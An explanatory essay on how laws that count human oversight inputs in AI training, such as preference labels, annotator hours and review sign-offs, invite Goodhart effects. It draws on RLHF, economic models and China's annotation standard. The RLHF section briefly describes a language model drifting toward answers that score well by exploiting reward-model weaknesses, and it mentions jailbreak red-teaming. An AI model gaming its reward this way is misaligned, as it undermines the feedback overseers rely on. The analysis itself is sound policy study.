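# Goodhart effects when rules count human oversight in AI training

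## Human feedback in AI training and how a rule can count it

Companies that build AI chatbots train them partly on the judgments of people who compare a chatbot's answers and record which ones are better. A government that wants people to stay involved in this training can require a minimum number of recorded judgments, hours of paid work, or qualified reviewers. These are countable inputs, quantities of human effort that an inspector can check. Rules that count them risk a Goodhart effect, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, in which a measure tends to become a worse guide to what it stood for once people are rewarded or penalized according to it. A developer could buy every judgment that a rule requires and end up with worse judgments than it had before.

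### From one comparison to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a training method that became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) breaks it into three steps. First, the developer trains a language model to follow instructions. Second, the developer collects people's preferences between answers and trains a separate model, the reward model, to predict them. Third, the developer adjusts the language model so that its answers earn higher scores from the reward model.

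*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), uses a real record as its running example. Someone asked whether the chatbot knew who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", who had left office in 2018. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and suggested checking a recent source. The person preferred GPT-4's answer. That choice, stored with the question and the two answers, is called a preference label. A person who makes such choices for training is called an annotator.

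The label doesn't show whether the person preferred the Ramaphosa answer because it was right, longer, or frank about its limits. Lambert points out that both answers may be wrong, since the person only picks the better of the two. Some developers let annotators grade how strongly they prefer an answer (Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale), but then reduce the grade to a choice between the two answers before training the reward model.

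The reward model gives every answer a score, *r*. In the standard version, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, the probability that people prefer answer *w* to answer *l* depends only on the gap between the two scores:

$$P(w \succ l) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_w - r_l)}}$$

Suppose a half-trained reward model scores the Ramaphosa answer 2.0 and the Zuma answer 0.5 (the numbers are invented). The formula converts the gap of 1.5 into a probability of about 82% that a person will prefer Ramaphosa. Training then adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices more probable. If the annotator picks Ramaphosa, training widens the gap with a push proportional to the remaining 18%. If a tired annotator clicks on Zuma by mistake, training narrows the gap with a push proportional to 82%. The mistaken click has about four and a half times as strong an effect, although a tally of labels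 counts each click as one.

In the last step, the language model writes answers to a large number of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. No annotator has to read these answers, so annotators' earlier mistakes affect the language model through the reward model. Liu and colleagues describe a penalty that developers add to keep the language model close to its starting point, because without it the model can drift toward answers that score well because of the reward model's weaknesses. This drift is a Goodhart effect in which the score is the target. A legal minimum can cause a different Goodhart effect earlier, when the firm decides which labels to buy.

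Preference labels are still used in AI training. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, for example, lists preference data among the texts used in training. Language models now make some preference labels, since they can also compare two answers. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human label costs about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a label from an AI model costs less than a cent. Despite the price difference, the leading laboratories still treat human labels as a competitive advantage, according to Lambert. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels contain a lot of random error and little systematic bias, while the reverse is true of AI labels.

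### Annotators, reviewers and red-teamers

Developers often buy human labels from specialist vendors. According to Lambert, the buyer and vendor first agree on detailed written instructions, including corner cases and priorities. The vendor then delivers the labels in weekly batches, over six weeks in a typical small contract worth around $500,000. The buyer expects to discard a larger share of the early batches because of quality problems, and Lambert thinks it likely that developers have spent millions of dollars on data that never reached a final model. A developer can therefore buy many more labels than it uses, so a rule that counts labels has to specify whether it means labels bought or labels used.

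Before an annotator's work is used in training, a reviewer approves or corrects it and signs it off. Once there is a model to test, red-teamers look for its faults by trying to make it fail. The developer can turn what they find into new training examples or use it as evidence when deciding whether to release the model.

The same workforce may do several of these jobs. Anthropic writes in the system card for Claude Opus 5, the testing and safety report published with the model, that workers hired through data platforms help with preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. The company also uses red-teaming by outside experts to assess catastrophic risks, but not every time. For Opus 5 it held no expert red-teaming sessions on chemical and biological weapons and relied on automated tests, because it judged the model no more capable in that area than an earlier one, Claude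 Mythos 5.

Software also carries out some red-team attacks. OpenAI reports that people inside and outside the company searched its model GPT-6 Astra for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards, and that automated attackers ran further rounds. A rule setting a minimum number of red-team tests would require far less human work if automated attacks counted toward it.

### What good feedback consists of

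Liu and colleagues describe human feedback as noisy and subjective, and say it varies from one annotator to the next. These are separate problems. It helps to split feedback quality into four parts, because a batch of labels can be excellent on three and still be nearly worthless.

A label is accurate if it matches the judgment that a careful, competent person would reach under the same instructions. It is inaccurate if, for example, the annotator prefers a fluent answer about a medicine without noticing that the dose is ten times too high. Some inaccuracy is random and averages out over many labels, but much of it is systematic. Lambert lists annotators' biases toward long answers, good openings, and answers that flatter the user's beliefs. If most annotators favor length, another hundred thousand labels from the same people will only strengthen the reward model's bias toward length.

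Consistency means that the same material gets the same judgment, whether from one person on different days or from different people following the same instructions. An annotator is inconsistent if they pick one answer in the morning and the other in the afternoon, when the same pair is shown in reverse order. Disagreement between people is harder to interpret. Two annotators may judge a joke differently because they have different senses of humor, and Lambert considers it an open question in the field whether developers should treat such disagreement as noise or as a signal.

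Independence means that each judgment comes from someone who looked at the answers and decided alone. If ten annotators copy the quickest of their group, their ten labels reflect only one judgment. If they all paste the pair into a chatbot and record its choice, the labels again reflect one judgment, and it isn't a human one. A milder concern is that when the same person writes the question and judges the answers, a model may win them over by agreeing with them. Lambert raises the question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, of whether different people should do the two tasks.

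A label's informativeness is how much it adds to what the reward model could already predict. A thousand comparisons between a sensible answer and gibberish can be accurate, consistent and independent, yet add almost no information. Information theory can roughly measure the difference. If the reward model correctly predicts that people will choose one answer 99% of the time, a label carries about 0.08 bits of information on average. A label can carry a full bit when the model gives both answers even odds because it has not yet learned which one people prefer.

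*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) recounts how the original RLHF method sought informative labels. It used several reward predictors and sent people the comparisons on which the predictors disagreed most. Labels also become less informative with time. Lambert reports that they work best on answers from the model in training, or a close relative of it, and that data a team cannot promptly use in training often goes stale. Old labels may therefore still satisfy a rule's count long after they have stopped being much use.

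### Inputs, processes, outputs and outcomes

A regulator that wants chatbots to give safe medical answers could require an input, such as 5,000 hours of annotators' time, or a process, such as a second reviewer for every label. It could also require an output, such as a measured error rate below 5% on gold items, which are tasks with known answers that the developer mixes unannounced into ordinary work. Or it could require the outcome itself, a chatbot whose medical answers are safe.

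The regulator cares about the outcome, and the input is the measure furthest from it. People can work the required hours carelessly, a second reviewer can approve everything unread, and a low error rate on gold items shows little if those items are easy. Even accurate labels do not guarantee a well-behaved model, because the reward model and the last stage of training come between the labels and the model's behavior. Measuring something closer to the outcome prevents some of these ways of complying without improving anything.

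Regulators still have sensible reasons to start by counting hours and labels rather than measuring error rates. One is that counts are cheaper to check. An inspector with no medical knowledge can check hours against payroll records and labels against a database, but can't measure an error rate until someone competent has determined the right answers.

Inputs also allow comparison between firms. An hour is the same unit at every company, at least on paper, but two error rates are comparable only if both firms tested on the same items. The European Union's disclosure form for training data shows the appeal of counting inputs. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the size of the data in ticked bands, measured in tokens (fragments of words), images or hours, but it describes the data that OpenAI and its vendors created only briefly and without a figure.

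Timing also matters, perhaps most of all. Harm from bad medical answers appears only after release, spread across many users and hard to trace to the training, but the hours and labels are recorded before the model goes on sale, when a regulator can still hold it back.

The easiest things to count in the human part of AI training are preference labels, hours worked and reviews signed off, reviewers' credentials, and red-team tests. Review is a process, but an inspector who checks a second review months later can see mostly the signature, so a process requirement easily becomes a count of signatures.

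The economics writer Dan Davies argues in *goodhart as epistemologist* that any system too large for one manager to keep track of needs measurements and reports. Davies thinks a manager could just about manage without figures that trigger action, but that this becomes less workable as the system grows. In practice, a regulator of a whole industry has to decide which figure to use.

### Goodhart's law in two wordings

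Goodhart's law began as a remark about monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks began to target the quantity of money in the economy, hoping to control inflation. Of the several measures of that quantity, each country tended to pick the one that had so far moved most steadily with national income. In an account that a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart recalls that many of these relationships had broken down by 1975. The oil shock and other upheavals could explain part of this, but Goodhart was struck that the worst breakdowns seemed to be in the measures that the authorities had chosen as targets.

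At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, called the British experience behind the remark "troublesome and at times unhappy". He later described the law as a humorous, throwaway line that rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The law is not a theorem, so evidence about preference labels is needed to tell whether it holds for them.

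The shorter, popular wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article on audit in British universities, *‘Improving ratings’*, which Cambridge University Press put online in 2009. According to the abstract, audits of higher education examine the students' education less than the institution's provision for it, so they measure an input in place of an outcome.

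In Goodhart's wording, what breaks down is a regularity, a relationship between two things such as the quantity of money and inflation, while Strathern's wording mentions only the measure. Davies thinks Strathern's version loses a good deal, and gives the thermostat as a counterexample. A thermostat targets the temperature it measures, and temperature remains a good measure. The number of smallpox infections is likewise a good target for anyone trying to eliminate smallpox. On this reading, the trouble comes from targeting a stand-in for the thing one wants, though Davies adds that people can also game a system in other ways.

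For rules on AI training, the 1975 wording is the more useful of the two. A count of labels stays accurate when a law requires it, but it may stop being good evidence of the feedback's quality. Before there is any rule, a developer that pays for many labels presumably wants a better model and has reason to check what it gets, whereas under a rule it buys some of the labels to satisfy the inspector.

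*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes a regulator that cannot act directly on its goal, *G*, so it acts on a proxy, *M*, and permits every state of affairs in which *M* reaches some threshold *c*. The paper defines a Goodhart effect as the collapse of the statistical relationship between *G* and *M* under this kind of pressure, and distinguishes four variants. A legal minimum number of labels closely fits this description, with the label count as *M* and feedback quality as *G*. A developer with 100,000 careless labels meets the condition *M* ≥ *c* whenever a developer with 100,000 careful labels does, and careless labels are usually cheaper.

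Regulators, like the firms they regulate, can have a motive to let the link weaken. Goodhart observes that authorities often want to show that a target they set has been met, so they may not intervene when they see the regulated manipulating the result.

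## Why a count stops tracking quality once compliance depends on it

Careless labels are cheaper than careful ones, but it does not follow that a developer will buy them as soon as a law counts both the same. The argument that it will has four premises:

1. The inspector checks the count and does not check feedback quality.
2. Feedback quality costs money or time.
3. A developer can reach the required count without it.
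4. The developer gains by saving that cost.

If all four are true, the law gives a developer no reason to buy better feedback than it would have bought anyway. Lawmakers who set a minimum presumably expect careful labels, but quality falls from that level toward whatever the developer wants for its own reasons, which could still be quite high.

### Testing the four premises

An inspector could also check quality. For example, a health ministry could take 500 labels from a developer's database and have physicians judge the same answers again. The first premise would then be false, but the rule would no longer be a pure count, and the ministry would have to pay for expert judgment that a pure count doesn't require.

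A court could also interpret the count in light of the law's purpose and refuse to accept 100,000 random clicks as 100,000 labels, but courts do not always do this. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article about laws that rely on a poor stand-in for their purpose, describes a 1992 US law that added royalties to the price of digital recording equipment. Its definition of a digital musical recording excluded anything stored on a computer's hard drive. When the record industry sued the maker of an early MP3 player, the appeals court followed the literal wording, although it acknowledged that this reading would "effectively eviscerate" the law. The article recommends stating a law's purpose in its text, but notes that there is little empirical evidence on whether such clauses work.

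A small amount of checking can even increase gaming. Gans and Kominers (2026), in *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank*, model markets in which a measure sets a price, such as a wage or the terms of a loan. If most of the variation in the measure comes from gaming, making it somewhat harder to game leads to more gaming, because the market's trust in the measure grows faster than the opportunities for gaming shrink. They find no such effect where the measure allocates a fixed number of places by rank. A pass-or-fail minimum matches neither case, so the result matters mainly to a regulator that plans to reward developers in proportion to a score.

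The second premise is easy to accept for long answers. Reading two 500-word answers takes about four minutes at 250 words a minute, while choosing one without reading either takes perhaps five seconds. For 100,000 labels, that comes to nearly 6,700 hours with reading and about 140 without. People sometimes take care without being paid for it. *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) cites an experiment in which workers responded to a generous piece rate with better work, although their income did not depend on quality. Annotators may well do the same, but they would still need the four minutes to read each pair of answers.

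Lawmakers could counter the third premise with a stricter definition, such as counting a label only if the annotator had both answers on screen for at least a minute. Firms tend to design around such definitions. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licenses to export advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia modified its A100 and H100 chips to comply and sold the modified versions in China until the department moved to block those too a year later. In *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2023) expect similar evasion of rules that apply only to models above a certain size or amount of computing power, since a developer could build several models below the threshold and combine their outputs.

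*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts how Volkswagen's engineers illegally evaded emissions limits with software that detected an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test was over. Nvidia's redesign was legal, which makes it the closer comparison for annotation. An annotator who opens a pair of answers, waits out the minute and clicks at random has met the definition, and it would be hard to prove that anyone broke the law.

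The fourth premise is the most doubtful, because developers want good feedback for commercial reasons. A developer that trains on careless labels gets a worse reward model and then a worse chatbot, which its customers may notice. Developers throw away poor batches from a new vendor even though no law requires it.

This interest protects the quality of the labels a developer would have bought anyway, but it does much less for those bought only to comply. Suppose a developer wants 60,000 labels and the law requires 100,000. The developer has already decided that the last 40,000 are not worth their price, so it has every reason to buy them as cheaply as possible and leave them out of training. The law then adds expense without making the chatbot better or worse.

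Developers and regulators also want good human feedback for different reasons. Customers pay for useful, pleasant answers, and some like to be flattered. They have less reason to pay for protection against rare harms to other people, which often worry regulators. Commercial interest may therefore keep feedback quality high for what sells and leave it low for the harms the law was meant to prevent.

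### Four ways the link can break

The premises describe a developer that responds to a rule by saving money. Manheim and Garrabrant show that a measure can also stop tracking a goal when no one is trying to get around the rule. They call their four variants of Goodhart's law regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart comes from ordinary noise, so it affects any inexact measure. In the simplest model, the measure is the goal plus a random error, *M* = *G* + error, so choosing cases with a high *M* also favors cases where the error happens to be high. Suppose a regulator assumes that the twenty developers with the most labels have the best feedback. Some of them have many labels because they value feedback, others because their vendor had idle staff that quarter. As a group, the twenty probably do have better feedback than the rest, but by less than their counts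 suggest.

In the extremal variant, the rule pushes the measure beyond the range in which anyone had observed its relationship to quality. For example, developers with 50,000 medical labels may have had better feedback than those with 10,000. If lawmakers then require two million, vendors may run out of people who can judge a medical answer and hire people who can't. The earlier relationship was real, but it depended on having enough qualified labelers.

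Causal Goodhart results from the regulator's own intervention. A developer may both buy many labels and get good ones because it has a well-run data team. A law that raises the number of labels does not change the team. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a teacher changing students' grades, which adds nothing to what the students have learned. A developer acting in good faith may still buy the extra labels without having anyone who knows how to write the instructions.

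In the adversarial variant, someone with different goals reacts to the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant cite the story, possibly a legend, that British authorities in India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect it. A developer could similarly inflate its label count by splitting one comparison into three questions (which answer is more accurate, which is clearer, and which is better overall) and recording three labels for one reading.

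The causal and adversarial variants matter most for a legal minimum, because the minimum is an intervention and developers know about it. Lawmakers can limit the extremal problem by keeping the minimum within the range they have data on. More data helps less against an adversary, who will adapt to whatever the regulator does with it.

### A broken link does not always mean worse feedback

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which restates Manheim and Garrabrant's analysis, adds that these mechanisms do not make every stand-in measure harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, make the point precisely. They write the measure as *M* = *G* + *ξ*, where *ξ* is the gap between measure and goal, and ask what happens as a regulator accepts only cases with ever higher *M*:

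| Case | Does *M* still correlate with *G* among the accepted cases? | What happens to the average *G*? |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | Yes | Rises to its maximum |
| Benign | The correlation fades to zero | Rises to its maximum |
| Weak | Not specified | Stays below its maximum |
| Strong | Not specified | Falls to its minimum |

The benign case arises, for example, when *G* and *ξ* are independent and both normally distributed. If the variance of *G* is four times that of *ξ*, then raising an already high threshold by one point raises the average *G* of the accepted cases by about 0.8. Yet *M* is almost useless for predicting *G* among those cases, because their values of *M* all lie just above the threshold. So even if a regulator finds label counts useless for telling compliant developers apart, it cannot conclude from this that the developers' feedback has become worse.

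Whether strict selection on a measure helps or harms depends largely on how often the gap between the measure and the goal is enormous. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that gaps with a long-tailed distribution, in which extreme values are not especially rare, favor a Goodhart effect. Label counts look vulnerable to this. An extremely high count is more likely to come from a script than from careful work, because a script can add a million clicks overnight and no team can make a million careful judgments that fast. However, the theorems are about thresholds that rise without limit, so they apply better to a contest for the highest count than to a fixed minimum, where a developer can stop as soon as it complies.

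### The multitask model

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) sought to explain why many jobs pay a fixed wage even when the employer could measure and reward part of the work. One of their examples is a bonus for teachers based on test scores. The tests measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking, so the bonus may lead teachers to neglect those qualities.

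In the two-task version of their model, a worker puts effort *t*₁ into a task the employer can measure and *t*₂ into one it cannot. The efforts bring the employer a benefit *B*(*t*₁, *t*₂) and cost the worker *C*(*t*₁, *t*₂). The employer pays a rate *α* for each unit of measured work. In the case of annotation, the regulator takes the employer's place and the developer takes the worker's, *t*₁ is the number of labels, and *t*₂ is the care that goes into them.

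Holmstrom and Milgrom do not assume that people work only for a reward. Teachers will teach some higher-order thinking without a bonus, just as developers will pay for some care without a law. With no reward for *t*₂, the worker raises it until a little more would start to feel like a cost, that is, until its marginal cost is zero. Now suppose the worker does one more unit of the measured task. To bring the marginal cost of *t*₂ back to zero, the worker has to change *t*₂ by

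$$\frac{dt_2}{dt_1} = -\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

Here *C*₁₂ is the amount by which more of one task raises the marginal cost of the other, and *C*₂₂ is how quickly the marginal cost of *t*₂ rises as *t*₂ itself grows. If *C*₁₂ is positive, the tasks compete, and each additional unit of measured work displaces *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ units of the unmeasured kind. The best rate of pay turns out to be

$$\alpha = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,\dfrac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}}{1 + r\sigma^2\left(C_{11} - \dfrac{C_{12}^2}{C_{22}}\right)}$$

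*B*₁ and *B*₂ are the benefits of one more unit of each task. The denominator lowers the reward when the measurement is noisy (*σ*² is the variance of its error) and the worker dislikes risk (*r*). The numerator determines whether there should be any reward at all. It is positive only if

$$B_1 > B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

In words, another unit of measured work has to be worth more than the unmeasured work it displaces.

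Suppose another thousand labels is worth 10 to the public and a unit of care is worth 30. If the thousand labels displace 0.2 units of care, the loss is 6, and a reward for labels still makes sense, though it should be weaker than if no care were lost. If they displace half a unit, the loss is 15, so the best reward is negative and the regulator would do better not to reward labels at all. If annotators instead learn to judge better by doing more comparisons, so that *C*₁₂ is negative, the reward should be stronger than it would be without this effect.

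Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider the extreme case of a contractor remodeling a house. The owner can measure whether the work is finished on time but not the attention to detail, which is indispensable. Because the contractor can shift effort freely between the two, any bonus for punctuality, however small, draws all the effort away from the details, making the job worthless. A fixed fee is better, even for a contractor who does not mind risk.

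The four premises implied that feedback quality settles at the level the developer wants for its own reasons. In the model, quality can end up lower than that when producing more labels and taking care over each one require the same people and money. An annotation team that has to produce twice as many labels in the same hours has half as long for each. Unlike a bonus, a legal minimum doesn't reward a developer for exceeding it, but up to that minimum, the threat of a fine works like a steep reward for quantity. A lower minimum or a smaller fine may therefore lead to better feedback than a higher minimum or a larger fine.

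Hong and colleagues tested the theory in five factories in the Chinese province of Fujian that made GPS devices, alarms and clocks. They offered workers an output bonus worth about 40% of base pay. Managers inspected quality only lightly and could not tell who had made a faulty item, but inspectors hired by the researchers secretly checked every unit. Across 126 workers, the bonus raised hourly output by 16.2% and the defect rate by 72.4%.

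Nearly all of the drop in quality came from workers on a flat hourly wage, whose output rose by 29.0% and whose defect rate almost doubled. Workers who already earned a piece rate produced only 3.7% more, with no statistically significant change in defects. This fits the idea that they were already working close to their limit before the bonus. If developers respond similarly, a new label minimum would harm quality most in teams that had never worked to a quota.

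Most earlier studies found little or no trade-off between quantity and quality. Hong and colleagues think this is because managers in those studies could usually see quality, even if they did not pay for it. An earlier experiment in one of the same factories, on tasks with visible quality, found that a quantity bonus did not reduce quality. This is good evidence for the first premise, but it concerns bonuses for individual workers, and a company facing a regulator may behave differently.

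### Four developers before and after a rule

An invented example shows how a count can stop tracking quality. Four developers, Alder, Birch, Cedar and Elm, buy preference labels when no law covers them. The more careful developers get more use out of labels, so they buy more. A regulator notices the pattern and requires each developer to have 150,000. Each developer keeps buying the labels it bought before and makes up the difference with the cheapest labels on the market, which are right half the time, no better than chance.

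| Developer | Labels before | Accuracy before | Labels after | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 120,000 | 90% | 150,000 | 82% |
| Birch | 90,000 | 85% | 150,000 | 71% |
| Cedar | 40,000 | 75% | 150,000 | 57% |
| Elm | 20,000 | 65% | 150,000 | 52% |

Before the rule, the correlation between count and accuracy is 0.98. A regulator that extended a straight line through the four points to 150,000 labels would expect an accuracy of about 98%. Instead, the total rises from 270,000 labels to 600,000, and overall accuracy falls from 84% to 65%. Everyone now has the same count, so the regulator cannot use it to distinguish Alder from Elm, although the difference between them is larger than before.

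This does more harm if the developers train on the clicks, because their reward models then learn from a good deal of noise. If they leave the clicks out of training, they waste some money, but their feedback is as good as it was.

The outcome is worse if budgets are fixed. Suppose an ordinary label costs $5 and a click costs $1. Alder can comply by giving up 7,500 of its 120,000 ordinary labels, while Cedar has to give up 27,500 of its 40,000. Elm cannot comply on its $100,000 budget even if it buys only clicks. The developers that start with the smallest amount of good feedback lose the largest share of it.

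Real developers would not all stop at the same number, especially if a higher count brought a further advantage, such as faster approval. But the remaining differences would depend more on how easily each developer could raise its count. In *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) distinguish a person's natural action, which is what they would do if nobody were judging them by it, from their gaming ability, which is how easily they can go beyond it. As the stakes rise, the action reveals more about gaming ability and less about the natural action.

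The leading example in Frankel and Kartik's *Improving Information*, a set of slides, makes it easy to see why. Let *η* be the number of labels that a developer would naturally buy, *γ* its gaming ability, *s* the stakes, and *x* the number it actually reports. The developer weighs the benefit of a good impression against a cost of (*x* − *η*)²/*γ* for departing from its natural number. If each additional label improves the regulator's impression by *b*, the developer's best choice is

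$$x = \eta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,b\,s\,\gamma$$

When the stakes are low, *x* is close to *η*, and the count reflects how much a developer values feedback. As the stakes rise, the second term can dominate, and a high count may mostly reflect an ability to get clicks cheaply. Frankel and Kartik also find that showing an action to more observers can leave the existing observers worse informed. Business customers who had been comparing developers by their label counts could therefore lose a useful guide once the regulator began to rely on it too.

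### When a count should hold up

Elm's feedback was poor before there was any rule, and one purpose of a legal minimum is to improve the worst firms. This has worked in child care. In *The Impact of Regulations on the Supply and Quality of Care*, Hotz and Xiao (2011) found that state regulation in the United States raised the quality of care, especially in higher-income areas. It also reduced the number of child care centers, especially in lower-income areas, so some families lost a place nearby. The Mercatus Center's *Regulation and the Cost of Child Care* argues that rules on group sizes and child–staff ratios target what is easy to observe, and that they raise the cost of care without necessarily affecting its quality.

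A minimum improves the worst firms if the cheapest way to meet it is still better than what they did before. A second adult in a room of toddlers probably helps even if that adult is not very attentive. But if a rule counts human judgments in AI training, firms can meet the minimum with random clicks, which are worse for a training set than no clicks.

A target can also distort people's decisions and still do good. From 2004, English hospitals had to discharge, admit or transfer 98% (later 95%) of emergency patients within four hours of arrival. Managers risked being fired for poor results, according to *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, found that doctors responded by treating patients more intensively and admitting more of them. Admitting a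 patient ends the measured wait, so some of the extra admissions may have been gaming. But affected patients spent 21 minutes less in the emergency department, and mortality fell by 14%.

Waiting is itself bad for patients, so a hospital that actually moved them through faster under the four-hour target achieved part of the policy's purpose. A label count lacks this advantage, because a preference label is valuable only for its effect on the reward model.

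A count should also keep tracking quality when carelessness costs the firm money. Hong and colleagues mention a well-known study of workers who installed car windshields for a piece rate and had to redo any faulty installation at their own expense, so they gained little by hurrying. A developer would have a similar incentive to be careful if it had to train its main product on every label it reported, since filler would make that product worse. It would not have that incentive if it could store the labels in a separate database and show them to the inspector once a year.

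The count is a more reliable measure of quality when careless review saves little time. Comparing two one-line answers takes a few seconds even when the annotator reads them, so a developer gains little if annotators click without reading. Careless review saves the most time on long, technical answers, which are also the ones a regulator is most likely to want a human to check.

*The Governance Misspecification Problem* borrows a defense of simple rules from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is much easier to follow and enforce than an instruction to drive safely, even though some people drive dangerously at 50 and others safely at 60. The comparison is fair, but a developer can reach 100,000 labels without anyone having read the answers, while a driver has to slow down to obey the limit.

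## What existing rules count

The legal minimum of 100,000 labels is an invented example. Neither China's general safety standard for AI chatbots nor the European Union's code of practice for the most advanced models contains a similar number. The Chinese standard requires a reviewer to approve every safety label, and assessors check this mainly by looking at records. In December 2024, the experts drafting the European code proposed counting engineers' hours, but they dropped the proposal three months later.

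### Annotation in China's general standard

China's national standard for generative AI services, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654, 2025), took effect on November 1, 2025. It covers the training data, the model and the service the public uses. Government bodies, universities and many companies in the industry, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, helped draft it.

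The standard separates functional annotation, which teaches a model to carry out tasks, from safety annotation, which makes its answers safer. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), a draft companion standard on annotation from the State Administration for Market Regulation, gives examples of both. In the functional example, someone planning a trip asks about Beijing. The better answer is several paragraphs long, and the worse one is a couple of vague sentences. In the safety example, someone asks how to run a red light safely. The better answer explains that this is illegal and dangerous, and the worse one recommends avoiding the cameras.

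Under the general standard, a developer must train its annotators in the relevant laws, the annotation rules, the software, and how to check annotations for quality and safety. It must then test them, and only those who pass may annotate. It must also retrain and retest them periodically, although the standard sets no interval. The developer must ensure that nobody both annotates and reviews the same task.

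For functional annotation, people must check a sample of every finished batch. The developer must re-annotate the batch if they find inaccurate content and discard it if they find illegal or "unhealthy" content. For safety annotation, at least one reviewer must approve each item.

That "at least one" is almost the only number in these clauses. They set no minimum for labels, annotators or hours, no pass mark for the annotators' test, and no sample size. They also don't require a person to make the labels, because the standard's definition of annotation includes automatic annotation. A developer could have a language model produce the labels and use people only to check them. People would then look at every safety item but only a sample of the functional ones.

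A reviewer's approval is also weaker evidence than a second, independent label. Separate roles stop annotators from approving their own work, but the standard lets reviewers see the annotator's choice before judging the answers themselves, and it is easy to agree with a choice someone else has already made.

### What an assessor checks

An appendix to the standard sets out reference methods for a safety assessment. Developers can use them to assess themselves, and the authorities or outside evaluators can use them too. The result for each requirement is pass or fail.

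| Requirement | What the assessor examines | Does the assessor judge any annotations? |
|---|---|---|
| Training of annotators | Records of when and how the training took place, who gave it and what it covered | No |
| Testing of annotators | Records of the test's rules, content and results, and of who received permission to annotate | No |
| Separate annotators and reviewers | At least 10 sets of documents, such as task assignments and work logs | No |
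| Sampling of functional batches | A spot-check record for each batch, and evidence that the developer redid or discarded faulty ones | No |
| Approval of safety items | A record for each item showing that it passed manual review | No |
| Clean training data | At least 4,000 items for each type of data, such as text or images; at least 96% must be acceptable | Only if the sample includes some |
| Safe answers | The chatbot's answers to at least 1,000 test questions; at least 90% must be acceptable | No, only the chatbot's answers |

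None of the five annotation checks requires the assessor to judge whether a label is right. Some of the records do describe an earlier test of judgment. For example, the annotators' test has to cover their ability to recognize safety risks, so good results are some evidence that they have this ability. But the developer writes the test and sets the passing standard.

To check that roles are separate, the assessor reviews the paperwork for a small sample of ten tasks. If the same person annotated and reviewed in 5% of tasks, a random sample of ten would include at least one such task about 40% of the time. The clause does not require random selection, although the standard does for several other checks, such as those on open-source data. A developer that could pick the ten tasks could leave out any in which one person did both jobs.

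The check on safety items is much more thorough because it covers every item, and software could quickly search the whole database for missing approvals. An assessor can therefore be nearly certain that each item has an approval, but the check doesn't show whether the reviewer read the item.

The sampling rule for functional batches gives developers an incentive to check few items. Suppose 5% of the items in every batch are inaccurate. A developer that samples 100 items per batch will find at least one inaccurate item more than 99% of the time and, on a literal reading of the rule, will have to redo nearly every batch. A developer that samples one item per batch will find an inaccurate item, and have to redo the batch, only about one time in twenty. Both can show a spot-check record for every batch.

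In the check on training data, people reread a sample of 4,000 items. The threshold is 96%, so up to 160 can be unacceptable. The sample is large enough to be informative. If 5% of the data were unacceptable, the expected number in the sample would be 200, and the developer would have less than a 1% chance of passing. The assessor also runs keyword searches or classification software on at least 10% of the data, with a threshold of 98%.

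An assessor would learn very little about preference labels from this check, however. A developer might have a billion text documents and 100,000 labels, and a sample of 4,000 items drawn from all of them together would probably contain no labels. The check is also mainly for illegal or otherwise prohibited content, so a label that marks the less helpful of two harmless answers as better would pass.

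The test of the chatbot's answers is closest to what the regulator wants. It also gives developers a reason to care about their safety labels, because a developer fails if reviewers approve everything unread and the chatbot then gives too many unsafe answers. This protection depends on the quality of the test questions and covers only the kinds of harm they test for.

All of these ways of complying on paper are inferred from the text, not from observing what Chinese developers do. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which translated the standard, says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, because competition in China's AI industry is fierce and companies release new models quickly.

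### The 30% and 5% figures

The 2024 draft of the annotation standard, GB/T 45674, contains two percentages that look much more like the targets in the theory of Goodhart effects. Safety annotations should make up at least 30% of the entries in a certain kind of training data, and the developer must discard the whole batch if more than 5% of safety annotations break the rules. The draft uses "should" for the 30% share and "shall" for the 5% limit, which suggests that the drafters meant the limit to be stricter.

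The State Administration for Market Regulation defines the share as

$$\text{safety share} = \frac{\text{safety entries}}{\text{all annotated entries in the dataset}}$$

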